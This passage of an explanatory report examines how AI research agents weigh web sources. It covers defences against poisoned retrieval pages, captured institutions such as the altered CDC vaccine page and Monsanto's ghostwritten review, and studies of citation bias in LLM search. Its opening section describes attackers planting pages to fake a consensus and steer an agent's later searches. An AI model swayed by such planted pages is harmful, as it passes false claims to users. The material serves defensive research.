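*PRA-RAG* (2026) applies a similar idea to small groups of pages and gives a condition for safety. If a search returns *K* pages, of which ε are poisoned, and the program examines every possible group of *n* pages, the condition is

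C(*K*, *n*) < 2 × C(*K* − ε, *n*)

where C(*K*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* pages from *K*. In words, more than half of the groups must contain no poisoned page. The condition gives these limits for ten pages:

| Pages in each group | Number of groups | Most poisoned pages it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 45 | 2 |
| 3 | 120 | 1 |

Larger groups of pages let the model combine facts from several of them, which many research questions require, but each poisoned page then contaminates more groups. When three of ten pages are poisoned, as in SearchGEO's fabricated consensus, the guarantee holds only for the version that reads pages one at a time.

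Even then, enough of the honest pages have to contain the answer. If only three of the seven honest pages address the question, there are three correct answers and three false ones. In a data void, false answers may outnumber correct ones. The guarantee also covers only one set of pages, but a research agent searches many times and bases later searches partly on what it has already read. Luo and colleagues' experiment shows how a planted page can affect those later searches.

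Combining defences doesn't necessarily remove these weaknesses. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) warns that defences can fail together if they all judge the retrieved pages as a group. It also notes that removing duplicates doesn't stop false pages written separately.

Answering from each page separately also gives each page one vote, so an attacker with six pages can outvote four honest publishers. An agent could instead look up who runs each site and give each owner one vote. That would make consensus harder to fake, because the attacker would need several publishers that appear unrelated when the agent checks them. None of these studies tested separate answers combined with one vote per owner.

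## How should an agent treat an authority that has been captured?

A captured source is an institution that keeps its name and standing while its statements now serve an interest other than accuracy, such as that of a company that pays for its research or a politician who controls its staff. Looking up who runs the website doesn't help, because the site really does belong to the institution. Capture can affect one subject and leave the rest of the institution's work dependable.

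### How capture differs from other faults

A respected source's page can be wrong for several other reasons, most of which have simpler remedies.

| Fault | Example | What an agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | An analyst at the transport authority misplaces a decimal point | Look for a correction or a second measurement |
| Outdated page | A page gives last year's pollution limit | Check the date and look for a newer version |
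| Retracted paper | A journal withdraws a study that other pages still cite | Look up the paper's current status |
| Hijacked site or account | An outsider takes control and posts a false announcement | Check the institution's other channels |
| Capture | The people in charge publish what suits them | Check the evidence behind the statement |

An authority that makes honest errors should overstate the fall in nitrogen dioxide about as often as it understates it. If eight known errors all made the congestion charge look more effective than it was, the chance of that happening by luck would be only 1 in 256.

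The people in charge of a captured institution won't disown its pages, because they approved them. By contrast, institutions usually disown a hijacked page or account quickly. In January 2024, someone took over the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and announced that the agency had approved a new kind of Bitcoin fund. The agency's chair said within minutes that the post was false.

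### Why reputation checks miss it

Capture changes almost nothing that a reputation check looks at. The institution keeps its name and web address, and other sites still link to it. If the transport authority started publishing only flattering figures, its PageRank in the earlier example would still be 0.24. The models in *Whose Facts Win?* would presumably still rank it above a newspaper, since they ranked government sources first.

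An authority's track record is slow to reveal capture. Suppose 900 of its last 1,000 claims were true, but only half of its claims are true after capture. After 50 new claims, its score will have dropped only from 90% to 88%. The old claims came from a process that no longer exists, so on a reliabilist view they are weak evidence about the new ones. An agent that suspects capture should score claims made before and after the suspected change separately.

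### Research with a hidden sponsor

In 2000, a toxicology journal published a review of Roundup, Monsanto's glyphosate-based weedkiller. Its three named authors disclosed no conflicts of interest and concluded that Roundup posed no health risk under present and expected conditions of use (Undark, 2025). In 2017, a lawsuit made Monsanto's internal emails public. Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026) quotes one in which an employee suggested that the company write a new paper and that outside scientists "just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review the same way.

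The journal has since retracted the review. The retraction notice, quoted in Nestle (2025), says that Monsanto employees apparently helped write the article without acknowledgement, that the authors may have received undisclosed payment, and that the review influenced regulators for decades. The Canadian Forest Service was among the bodies that cited the review as evidence of glyphosate's safety, according to TerraDaily.

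Monsanto captured the review's named authors. If the journal's editors didn't know about the company's part in the writing, it deceived the journal without capturing it. An agent that checked the review in 2016 would have found that it appeared in a scientific journal, declared no conflicts of interest and was cited by official bodies. From 2017, a search for the authors' names and "Monsanto" could have turned up the emails, but a check for retractions would have found nothing until 2025.

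The sugar industry also commissioned and paid for a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967, according to *In defense of sugar*, a study of the industry's public relations. The review's senior author, Fredrick Stare, chaired Harvard's nutrition department. According to the study, the review stressed the uncertainty of the evidence linking sugar to heart disease and overstated the certainty of the evidence against saturated fat.

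An industry can also influence which questions scientists study. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* examines the sugar industry's influence on a tooth decay programme that a US federal research institute launched in 1971. Its main evidence is 319 industry documents that one of the researchers found in 2010 among a chemist's papers in a university archive. *The Impact of Free Sugar on Human Health* notes that some people contest accounts of this kind.

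Influence over a research agenda is especially hard for an agent to detect, because every resulting study can be accurate. If nobody funds research into whether eating less sugar would prevent tooth decay, an agent will find no studies showing that it would. The agent could easily mistake that gap for evidence that sugar doesn't matter much.

### A government page that changed

An August 2025 copy of *Autism and Vaccines*, a web page by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), says that studies have shown no link between the two. The agency changed the page on 19 November 2025, according to The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims*. The current version calls the agency's former position "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that research hasn't excluded infant vaccines as a cause. It also says that health authorities have ignored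 studies supporting a link.

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime opponent of vaccines, said he had ordered the change to the CDC's website, according to the Partnership to Fight Infectious Disease's *Medical, Public Health, and Congressional Leaders Condemn CDC Website Changes* (2025). CDC officials told CBS News that political appointees at the health department had made the change without input from the relevant staff (*CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines*). A department spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that the update reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science". Sean O'Leary, who chairs a committee of the American Academy of Pediatrics, told the same newspaper that he didn't know whether people could still trust information from the CDC.

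The page's wording also became part of political bargaining. The heading "Vaccines do not cause Autism" stayed, with an asterisk. KFF Health News links this to a promise Senator Bill Cassidy said he had obtained before voting to confirm Kennedy. In July 2026, Cassidy was withholding support for Erica Schwartz, the president's nominee to lead the CDC. The health department then removed the page's reference to him, according to NOTUS's *Senate Committee Advances Trump’s CDC Picks After Bill Cassidy Relents*. The department also added a sentence saying that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. Cassidy called this a sign of good faith and backed Schwartz, although the main claim about infant vaccines remained, according to CIDRAP's *Cassidy clears the way for CDC nominee*.

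An agent should therefore give little weight to the heading or the text below it. The heading is true, but the political agreement would have kept it there even if it were false. Its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the agent has to get its evidence about vaccines from the research.

The July revision of the CDC's page also kept a 2010 study that linked the hepatitis B vaccine to autism in boys. NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism* reports that the study's publisher had retracted it in May, after a statistical reviewer found fundamental flaws. A copy of the page saved in September still described the study as having met criteria for reliability. An agent that checked only whether the page was current would repeat the retracted finding.

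By August 2026, President Trump had ordered changes to childhood vaccination and publicly blamed vaccines for a rise in autism. *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that Kennedy's research had not yet produced evidence of a link. Many pediatricians had stopped sending families to the CDC, and *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) describes some who were writing their own guidance.

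The new statement can change readers' minds. In *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), an experiment led by the psychologist Robert Böhm, 2,989 American adults read the old statement, the new one or neither. Those who read the new one judged vaccines riskier and were less inclined to get vaccinated, according to CIDRAP's *Words matter*. They also trusted the CDC less, and the effects were similar whatever the readers' politics. Both statements came from the CDC, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the agency's name.

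Nobody seems to have published a test of how chatbots treated the changed page. This matters because models have relied on the CDC for this subject. According to the health policy organisation KFF, ChatGPT in 2023 named specific agencies such as the CDC only when people asked about COVID or vaccines.

The nearest evidence comes from *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), which scored answers about vaccine safety from 0 (anti-vaccine) to 10 (the scientific consensus). When users gave no information about themselves, GPT's answers averaged 9.80 and Claude's 8.44. Users' stated views on vaccines shifted GPT's answers only slightly and Claude's not at all. A single model did all the scoring. The audit measured only the answers' stance, so it can't show whether the models read the new page and discounted it or never read it.

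### What capture does to a report's weight

The agent still starts with a 20% probability that the congestion charge cut nitrogen dioxide by at least a tenth. An honest transport authority would report such a cut 80% of the time if it had happened and 20% of the time if it hadn't. But this authority runs the charge, so suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it would report the cut whether or not it happened.

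probability of the report if the claim is true = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.80 = 0.90

probability of the report if the claim is false = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.20 = 0.60

likelihood ratio = 0.90 ÷ 0.60 = 1.5

new odds = 1/4 × 1.5 = 0.375, a probability of 27%

| Chance that the authority would make the claim regardless | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 50% |
| 10% | 2.9 | 42% |
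| 25% | 2.1 | 35% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 100% | 1 | 20% |

The ratios match those for a source that may have copied another, because a copier also repeats a claim whether or not it is true. They never fall below 1, so the report is never evidence that the charge failed. An agent that is sure of the capture should ignore the report, because a captured authority would announce success whether or not the charge succeeded.

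Suppose the authority reports that the charge did not cut nitrogen dioxide by a tenth. A captured authority would never report this, while an honest one would report it 80% of the time if the charge had fallen short and 20% of the time if it hadn't.

probability of the report if the charge fell short = ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.80 = 0.40

probability of the report if it did not = ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.20 = 0.10

likelihood ratio = 0.40 ÷ 0.10 = 4

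A statement against the captor's interest keeps its full likelihood ratio of 4, because only an honest authority would make it. It raises the odds that the charge fell short from 4:1 to 16:1, a probability of 94%. The agent doesn't need an accurate estimate of the chance of capture, since that chance cancels out of the ratio.

This works less well if a captured source makes concessions to seem honest. If a captured authority would admit failure 20% of the time whatever the facts, the ratio drops to (0.10 + 0.40) ÷ (0.10 + 0.10), or 2.5. An agent should therefore give more weight to admissions that damage the source than to minor ones, such as an admission that its website was slow last year.

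The CDC's changed page includes a more damaging admission, that official reviews found no association between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and rated the strength of this evidence as high. The page goes on to criticise the studies, but an opponent of vaccines would be unlikely to volunteer this point. So the admission is better evidence than the rest of the page, though the reviews themselves are better still.

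### Signs an agent can check

An agent that reads only the current version of a page may not know what has been removed. Comparing it with archived versions takes little effort and doesn't require the agent to trust the institution's critics. The old CDC page cited a 2013 study which found that children with and without autism had received the same total amount of antigens, the substances in vaccines that prompt an immune response. It also mentioned nine studies that found no link between autism and thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. The new page mentions neither, yet it says that no studies support the claim that the vaccines given in a child's first year do not cause autism.

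A reversal is more suspicious when no new evidence explains it. Agencies should change their advice after a large new trial, and an agent that treated every change as a warning would trust them less for responding to evidence. The CDC page lists four reviews of the whooping cough vaccine and autism, published between 1991 and 2021. All four were available when the agency last updated the old text, in December 2024, so they can't explain why it reversed its position in 2025.

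Changes of leadership are easy to find, but they're weak evidence of capture. KFF Health News' *Trump’s CDC Nominee Praises Vaccines, Without Vowing Independence From Kennedy* reports that Kennedy had ousted the previous CDC director. Scientific American's *Trump CDC pick Erica Schwartz confirmed* reports that the agency had gone almost a year without a full-time leader when the Senate confirmed Schwartz. But new governments routinely replace agency heads, and most of the science on the agencies' websites stays the same. Reports that appointees bypassed the responsible staff are much stronger evidence, because a captured agency is far more likely to do that than an honest one. Like a change of leadership, a change of funder is a reason to look more closely, and the agent should then ask who can edit or block what the institution publishes.

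An agent can also compare an institution with its counterparts abroad, provided those counterparts did their own research. The old CDC page listed two large Danish studies, one on the MMR vaccine and one on thimerosal. On the new page, the CDC objects that Danish children follow a different vaccination schedule. That is a good reason to be cautious about applying the Danish results to American children, but it isn't evidence of a link between vaccines and autism.

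Reading the underlying studies takes the most work and is usually the most informative. For example, the CDC page describes a large Danish study of aluminium in vaccines, which found no increased risk of developmental disorders. The page also highlights one result from the supplementary material, a 67% higher risk of Asperger's syndrome per milligram of aluminium in one group of children. A study that makes 20 independent comparisons has a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" result by luck alone, so a result selected this way needs confirmation before it counts as strong evidence.

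Some of the page's quotations are accurate, including one from a 2012 review that found the evidence on diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccines inadequate to accept or reject a link with autism. But a lack of studies on one vaccine isn't a reason to suspect it, and no number of studies can rule out every possible effect. An agent can report that research has found no link between vaccines and autism, and add that scientists have studied some vaccines more than others.

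The agent should then limit its suspicion to the subjects the captor cares about. One scientist told The Transmitter that most of the CDC's other pages about autism were still accurate. But former CDC officials said people could no longer trust the agency's vaccine-safety pages, according to the Associated Press' *CDC website changed to contradict scientific conclusion that vaccines don’t cause autism* (2025). Neither view gives an agent much reason to discard the CDC's figures on food poisoning.

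### When every disagreement looks like capture

Most evidence that an institution has been captured comes from other sources, such as reporters, medical associations and former employees. Anyone who trusts the institution can reply that those sources are the captured ones. The new CDC page makes this kind of charge against the old one when it says that federal agencies spread the statement that vaccines don't cause autism "to prevent vaccine hesitancy", which is an interest other than accuracy.

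The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen analysed this kind of conflict in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020). In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear other relevant voices, often by accident. In an echo chamber, they may hear those voices but have learned to distrust them. Exposure to missing information can burst a bubble, but it can strengthen an echo chamber. If a leader has told followers that outsiders will lie about a subject, each outsider who disagrees seems to prove the leader right. The followers may reason carefully from what the people they trust have told them, and Nguyen stresses that they needn't be stupid or lazy.

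An agent can get into the same position with correct arithmetic. Suppose it starts with a 50% chance that an institution is captured, and that a captured institution would always make the claims in question. An honest one, as before, reports 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. If the agent gives a claim a 5% chance of being true, then

probability that an honest institution makes the claim = 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.23

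probability of capture after the claim = 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.23) = 81%

If the agent had given the claim a 95% chance of being true, it would expect an honest institution to make the claim 77% of the time, and its estimate of the probability of capture would rise only to 56%.

| What the institution has said | Probability of capture |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| One claim the agent thought 95% likely | 56% |
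| Three such claims | 69% |
| One claim the agent thought 5% likely | 81% |
| Three such claims | 99% |

After two unwelcome claims, the third has a likelihood ratio of only 1.03, so the institution can hardly change the agent's mind any more, even if all three claims are true. The weak point is the 5%, because if the agent took it from sources that it never checked for capture, a captured source could lead it to dismiss an honest one.

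Nguyen's remedy for a person in an echo chamber is a "social-epistemic reboot", in which they set aside their beliefs about whom to trust and start again by trusting everyone equally. An agent can't do this with the whole web, because content farms and planted pages would benefit most. But it could give the main institutions in a dispute the same starting reliability and compare the result with its usual answer. If the two differ greatly, its conclusion rests mainly on whom it already trusted, and the agent should say so in its report. None of the agent studies described so far tested this.

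### The same tests for both sides

To apply the same standards to both sides, an agent would need to look for evidence of capture that doesn't depend on who is right about the disputed claim. Monsanto's emails show how the company worked whether or not glyphosate is safe. Kennedy's statement that he ordered the change and the saved copies of the page don't depend on whether vaccines cause autism, and the agent can use them without taking the word of his critics. The CDC's current disagreement with pediatricians is weaker evidence, because an honest agency that had made a discovery would disagree with them too.

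The agent should also apply each test to both sides. If a hidden payment counts against Monsanto's reviewers, it counts against Andrew Wakefield, whose 1998 paper started the scare about the MMR vaccine. A law firm had paid him, according to the Center for Science in the Public Interest's *Vaccines don’t cause autism. Here’s how we know* (2026). The agent should trust the old CDC page somewhat less too, because the agency promotes vaccination and had a reason to reassure parents. The agent can set aside both versions of the page and Wakefield's paper and still reach a conclusion, because large studies by separate teams in several countries found no link between the vaccine and autism.

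Third, an agent's designer must decide in advance what would restore trust. For the CDC page, the designer might require that staff scientists regain control of the text and that the retracted study be removed. A new director alone wouldn't be enough, even one who speaks well of vaccines, as Schwartz did at her hearing. Without such conditions, a source that loses trust has no way to regain it, and the agent ends up in the echo chamber that Nguyen describes.

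The glyphosate dispute is harder to settle. In July 2026, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues argued in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* that the journal should reverse its retraction of the review. Retraction Watch had reported in June that a publisher was investigating two more papers on glyphosate's safety after complaints about ghostwriting. An agent should check the interests of both the review's defenders and its critics, including any work for either side in the lawsuits.

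An agent can treat the review's conclusion as a company's opinion of its own product without deciding whether the journal was right, because the emails will still be a reason to think that Monsanto had a large part in writing the review even if the journal reinstates it. That opinion and the retraction both have likelihood ratios near 1 as evidence about whether glyphosate causes cancer, so the agent should set them aside and estimate the risk from the remaining studies. If the findings of those studies differ according to who paid for them, the agent should report the question as open and say what kind of study could settle it, such as a large one funded by neither the manufacturer nor the people suing it.

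## Can rules about trusted sources entrench institutional bias?

An agent can give an institution too much weight and its rivals too little, even if nobody has captured the institution. Every research agent has a source-trust policy, the rules it uses to weight sources, whether someone wrote them down or the model learned them in training. The policy entrenches a bias if following it keeps the agent from finding out that the policy is wrong.

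### Sources the agent never tries

Suppose publisher A is right 80% of the time and is rated 80%. Publisher B is right 90% of the time but is rated only 60%, perhaps because it is new or writes in a language the raters don't read. Both cover the same subjects, and the agent always consults the publisher with the higher rating. Over 1,000 questions, it gets 800 right answers from A, when it would have gotten 900 from B. Because it never consults B, it never learns that B's rating is too low.

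An agent can correct the opposite mistake, rating a source too highly. Publisher C is right 60% of the time but is rated at 90%, so the agent consults it. If the rating counts for as much as ten checked claims, C's rating falls to A's 80% after the agent checks five more claims and finds three of them right ((9 + 3) ÷ (10 + 5) = 80%). So an agent that learns from results tends to drop overrated sources while continuing to ignore underrated ones. An agent that seldom finds out which answers were right, as is usual, corrects neither mistake.

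### How citations lead to more citations

Two equally accurate newspapers might have 55 and 45 links from other sites. If agents cite them in proportion to their links, and each citation leads to one new link, the first paper's share should stay at about 55%. But if agents always cite the paper with more links, the first paper gets all of the next 100 citations and ends up with 155 links to 45, or 78%, though its reporting is no better. Search engines then rank it higher, and its name appears more often in the text used to train the next models. In 1968, the sociologist Robert Merton described a similar pattern among scientists and called it the Matthew effect. Well-known researchers get more credit than unknown ones for similar work, which makes them even better known.

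Nobody has measured this whole loop for AI agents, and some parts of it may be weak. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) quotes an estimate that users click only about one in twenty of the links AI systems cite, so a citation may bring a publisher few new readers.

The effect is larger if models share preferences, as they often did in Khan and colleagues' tests. Suppose each of five models overlooks a fifth of all good sources. All five will miss about one good source in 3,000 if they err independently, but one in five if their preferences are identical.

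Real models fall somewhere in between. Carragher compared how often five AI systems cited each news outlet in a country. Two systems' rankings typically had a correlation of 0.65, while their shared tendency to cite popular outlets would alone produce a correlation of only about 0.26. But Yang (2025) found in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* that the outlets cited most differed considerably between companies' models. OpenAI's models cited Reuters most often, Perplexity's the BBC, and Google's the Indian site indiatimes.com. Switching products may therefore be more likely to bring up a different famous outlet than an obscure one.

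### Fewer outlets

Yang analysed 366,000 citations from conversations that people had with 12 AI search models in spring 2025. About 9% of the citations were to news outlets. The 20 most-cited outlets received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, and Reuters alone received 22.8%. The top 20 received 31.9% of the news citations from Google's models and 28.5% of those from Perplexity's.

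People also read a few outlets far more than the rest, so Carragher compared the concentration of citations with that of web traffic. The measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of squared market shares, which competition regulators also use. Citations were more concentrated than traffic for all five systems, by a median factor of 1.23 for Grok and 2.08 for Gemini. A factor of 2.08 is like going from ten equally popular outlets to about five. Some of this is unavoidable because an answer has room for only a few sources.

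Carragher also estimated the effect of all search traffic passing through Google's AI Overviews, with readers following the citations. The concentration of US news ownership would rise by 33.3%, compared with 9.9% from the merger that put CBS News and CNN under one owner in October 2026. This scenario is a hypothetical extreme, but no media regulator reviews changes in a model's citations as it would a merger.

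### Country and language

Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, asked search engines and language models about 1,901 events in nine countries. For people searching from their own country in its main language, only 41.3% of the news outlets that search engines returned were domestic. The share was 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points lower for the four language models, all of which date from 2025 or earlier.

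A preference for foreign sources can make answers less accurate. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on questions written from each day's BBC reports in six languages. Average accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89% to 91% in the other languages. When answering in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages often gave different details from the Hindi reports.

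The language of a search strongly affects which countries' institutions appear. In *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026), English questions sent from smaller countries mostly brought up American and international institutions. Asking the same questions in the national language raised the local share to 57.5% in Japan and 36.4% in South Korea. But searching in the local language helps an agent only if there are local sources to find. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), which covers mental health questions in seven languages, national websites received 38.0% of citations for Japanese and Spanish but 3.3% for Twi and Nepali, and ChatGPT cited nothing in a third of its Twi answers.

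Local sources aren't always better, though. Carragher found that state-controlled media received 6.0% of the citations to a country's outlets when people asked in English and 16.7% when they asked in the country's own language, an increase due mainly to Russia and China. A rule to prefer local outlets would help with news from Kanpur, but it would favour the government's version in news from Moscow.

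### Political leaning

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, gave five models from 2024 a set of 1,340 questions. With each question came two articles on the same event, one from a left-leaning American outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. They scored the citations with an index:

(left citations − right citations) ÷ (left citations + right citations)

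All five models cited left-leaning outlets more often than right-leaning ones, with scores from 5.0% to 10.6%. GPT-4o's score of 9.2% means it made about 55 citations of left-leaning outlets for every 45 of right-leaning ones. Conventional search methods scored between −3% and 2% on the same articles.

The models' political lean came mostly from the outlets' names. It shrank when the researchers removed the names, and it largely followed the names when they swapped them between articles. GPT-4o could tell an article's political side from its text only 64% of the time, but from the outlet's name alone almost every time.

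Newer models show a similar lean. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, gave six recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic a fixed set of search results on the American midterm elections, with equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles, plus one containing a false or conspiratorial claim. On a scale from −1 (all left) to 1 (all right), the models' first three citations averaged from −0.10 (Claude Fable 5.1) to −0.36 (GPT-6.1 Sol). The direction of the lean can depend on the baseline, however. *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini emphasised right-leaning outlets more than Google News did.

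### Papers that already have prestige

Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, asked eight models to recommend one of ten computer science papers. They then swapped signs of prestige, such as journal, author affiliations and citation counts, between high-status and low-status papers, without changing the titles or abstracts. The recommendation changed 39.2% of the time overall, and 22% to 27% of the time for the three most capable models. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the models ran at settings that let their answers vary between runs.

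The types of papers the models chose are better evidence. High-status papers made up 30% of each list. They received 52.1% of the recommendations when shown with their own details and 32.5% after the swap, so most of their advantage came from those details. Yet giving a middling paper a false elite record barely helped it. Models chose such papers 27.1% of the time, compared with 25.6% expected by chance, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them less often than chance.

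Models also share preferences that don't depend on visible prestige. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 120 real papers on one machine-learning technique, invented new author names, shuffled the dates and hid the journals and citation counts. Eleven models wrote short articles, citing at most ten of 30 randomly selected papers in each. If the models had chosen at random, the 12 papers each model cited most would have received 15.6% of its citations. The actual share ranged from 23.3% to 30.2% across models. Each model also left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although each had been among its options about 30 times.

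The models largely favoured the same papers. A single ranking accounted for about 70% of the variation in their preferences, and even the best mixture of models left 55% of the excess concentration in place. Eight human experts who did part of the same task showed no comparable shared preference, though one of them did most of that work. The experiment can't show whether the models recognised better papers or merely papers written in a style that tends to get cited.

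*Who Gets Cited?* (2025) reviews earlier research in which models choosing references strongly favoured papers that already had many citations, but showed less bias by country, gender and ethnicity than human authors do.

### Credibility deficits

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker says a speaker suffers a credibility deficit when people believe them less than the evidence warrants. She calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice about the speaker's identity causes the deficit. One of her main examples is Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a Black man whose truthful testimony a white jury rejects. The jury wrongs Robinson as someone who knows things, and also gets the facts wrong. Fricker doesn't count honest mistakes as injustices, so if publisher B has a low rating only because it is new, the rating isn't unjust in her sense.

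Elizabeth Anderson, another philosopher, argued in 2012 that institutions can unfairly deny people credibility even when no individual is prejudiced. Listeners reasonably look for markers of credibility such as education and standard grammar, but a society may have denied some groups the chance to acquire them. AI research agents look for markers too, and a good epidemiologist at a small university in Ghana may have fewer citations, no article in a famous journal and a website that few others link to. Even if each marker is a fair guide to reliability on average, together they may keep an agent from reading her work.

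Fricker proposes that hearers notice when prejudice may have lowered their trust and raise it again. An agent could find out how far to raise its trust by checking some of the source's claims, as with publisher B.

### When the WHO was slow to change

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on Twitter that COVID-19 was not airborne, and labelled this a fact. It said the disease spread mainly through droplets that soon fall to the ground, which made distance and hand washing seem more important than ventilation. Specialists in airborne particles disagreed, citing cases such as a choir rehearsal in Washington State where one singer apparently infected about 50 others.

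In July 2020 Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of COVID-19*, an appeal that 239 scientists supported. Within days the WHO said it couldn't rule out airborne spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. It didn't state plainly in its public guidance until 2021 that the virus could travel through the air beyond close range. Soumya Swaminathan, its chief scientist during that period, later said the WHO should have done this much earlier.

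During this period YouTube banned medical claims about COVID that contradicted the WHO. An agent with the same rule would have rejected Morawska and Milton's appeal. A better agent would have reported the WHO's position, said that many specialists in the physics of airborne particles disputed it, and mentioned opening a window as an easy precaution in case they were right.

### Why established sources often deserve their advantage

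Most people who contradicted the WHO in 2020 were wrong. Some blamed 5G masts for the disease, and others promoted bleach as a cure. An agent that trusted every dissenter more because Morawska was right would have spread a lot of dangerous misinformation.

Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 challenges to official health guidance turn out to be right. An agent that always sides with the authority is wrong 30 times, compared with 970 times for one that always sides with the challenger. Suppose also that many specialists publicly support 60% of the correct challenges but only 2% of the mistaken ones. They would then support 18 correct challenges and about 19 mistaken ones. The agent should report those roughly 37 disputes as open and follow the authority in the rest, where it will be wrong 12 times. This is a strong argument for trusting institutions by default but treating a question as open when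 many specialists dispute the official position.

The citation studies are also consistent with models choosing sources sensibly. Yang classed between 89.7% and 96.2% of the news citations as high-quality, depending on the company. Most went to centrist outlets, and left-leaning outlets received between 14.5% and 26.3%. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* found that the sources GPT models cited tended to be both left-leaning and highly credible. If a country's most accurate outlets tend to lean one way, the citations of an agent that chose sources only for accuracy would lean that way too. Dai and colleagues matched their articles by event and relevance but didn't check which outlets were more accurate, so their index can't show how much of the lean is unwarranted. The quality ratings can't settle this either, because the raters may share a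 political bias.

The measure of political leaning can also mislead. Yang's scores are based on whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared an outlet's links on Twitter, so an outlet can be scored as left-leaning because Democrats share its links, whatever its articles say.

Forcing an agent to cite both sides equally would also create errors. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined coverage of global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. Just over half of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural changes alone explained it. Scientists were nowhere near evenly divided, so readers who trusted this balance would have badly misjudged the evidence.

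### Who writes the rules?

Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks for scepticism towards unreliable websites, but it also says that seeking the truth can require disagreeing with experts, and it warns against false balance. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. That works well when acceptance follows the evidence, but in June 2020 there was growing evidence that COVID-19 was airborne and little official acceptance of it.

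These documents state general principles and don't rank publishers. The ranking happens mostly in training and in the search engine, where publishers can't see it. The companies' business agreements may matter more than their principles. By the time Yang's data were collected, OpenAI had announced partnerships with the publishers of most of the ten news sites that its models cited most. The Associated Press, the *Financial Times*, Axios, *Time* and *El País* alone received 32% of its models' news citations. This doesn't prove that OpenAI favours its partners, because an agreement may just let its models open articles that they otherwise couldn't. But small newspapers have less to offer when negotiating these agreements.

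Publishers without an agreement often block AI systems. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, cites a finding that 71% of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their pages for answers. It argues that this pushes models towards state media, which is free. Carragher's results only partly support this argument, because with English prompts, none of the five systems cited state-controlled outlets significantly more than their traffic would predict.

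Outside raters have their own interests. On 12 May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its browser extension would label the sources cited in ChatGPT and Gemini, but the labels appear only after the model has chosen its sources. In June, NewsGuard (2026) launched its own news chatbot, which answers only from 12,000 publishers that NewsGuard's journalists have vetted, and the company pays the publishers cited. A bad review can therefore deprive a publisher of income as well as damage its reputation.

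Politicians put pressure on raters too. In June 2024 the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee opened an inquiry into NewsGuard. That November Brendan Carr, who soon afterwards became chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, asked large technology companies about their dealings with NewsGuard and described a "censorship cartel". NewsGuard calls its ratings nonpartisan. If a rater softened its scores to avoid an inquiry, every agent that used those scores would inherit the bias.

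Wikipedia offers a more open model. Its volunteer editors keep a public list of sources they have repeatedly debated, with categories from "generally reliable" to "deprecated", which means editors should usually avoid the source. Each entry summarises the reasons and links to the discussions behind it. A source can have separate entries for different subjects. Fox News, for example, has one for its coverage of politics and science and another for its other news. Anyone can start a new discussion and present evidence, and editors have changed many ratings this way.

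A developer could use the list as a starting point, but the editors are volunteers who don't represent the public, and they judge sources by the needs of an English-language encyclopedia. Most publishers are missing from the list only because editors haven't argued about them often enough. Openness also doesn't prevent political pressure. In October 2025, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, alleging ideological bias and including the source list among his complaints.

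### What might reduce the bias?

Trying unfamiliar sources directly addresses the problem of publisher B. If B's 60% rating counts for as much as ten checked claims, and the agent checks 20 more and finds 18 correct, B's rating rises to (6 + 18) ÷ (10 + 20) = 80%, the same as A's. If the rating counts for fifty claims, B needs 100 more checks at the same 90% accuracy to match A. The agent can keep answering from A during the test, so it loses only time if B turns out to deserve its low rating.

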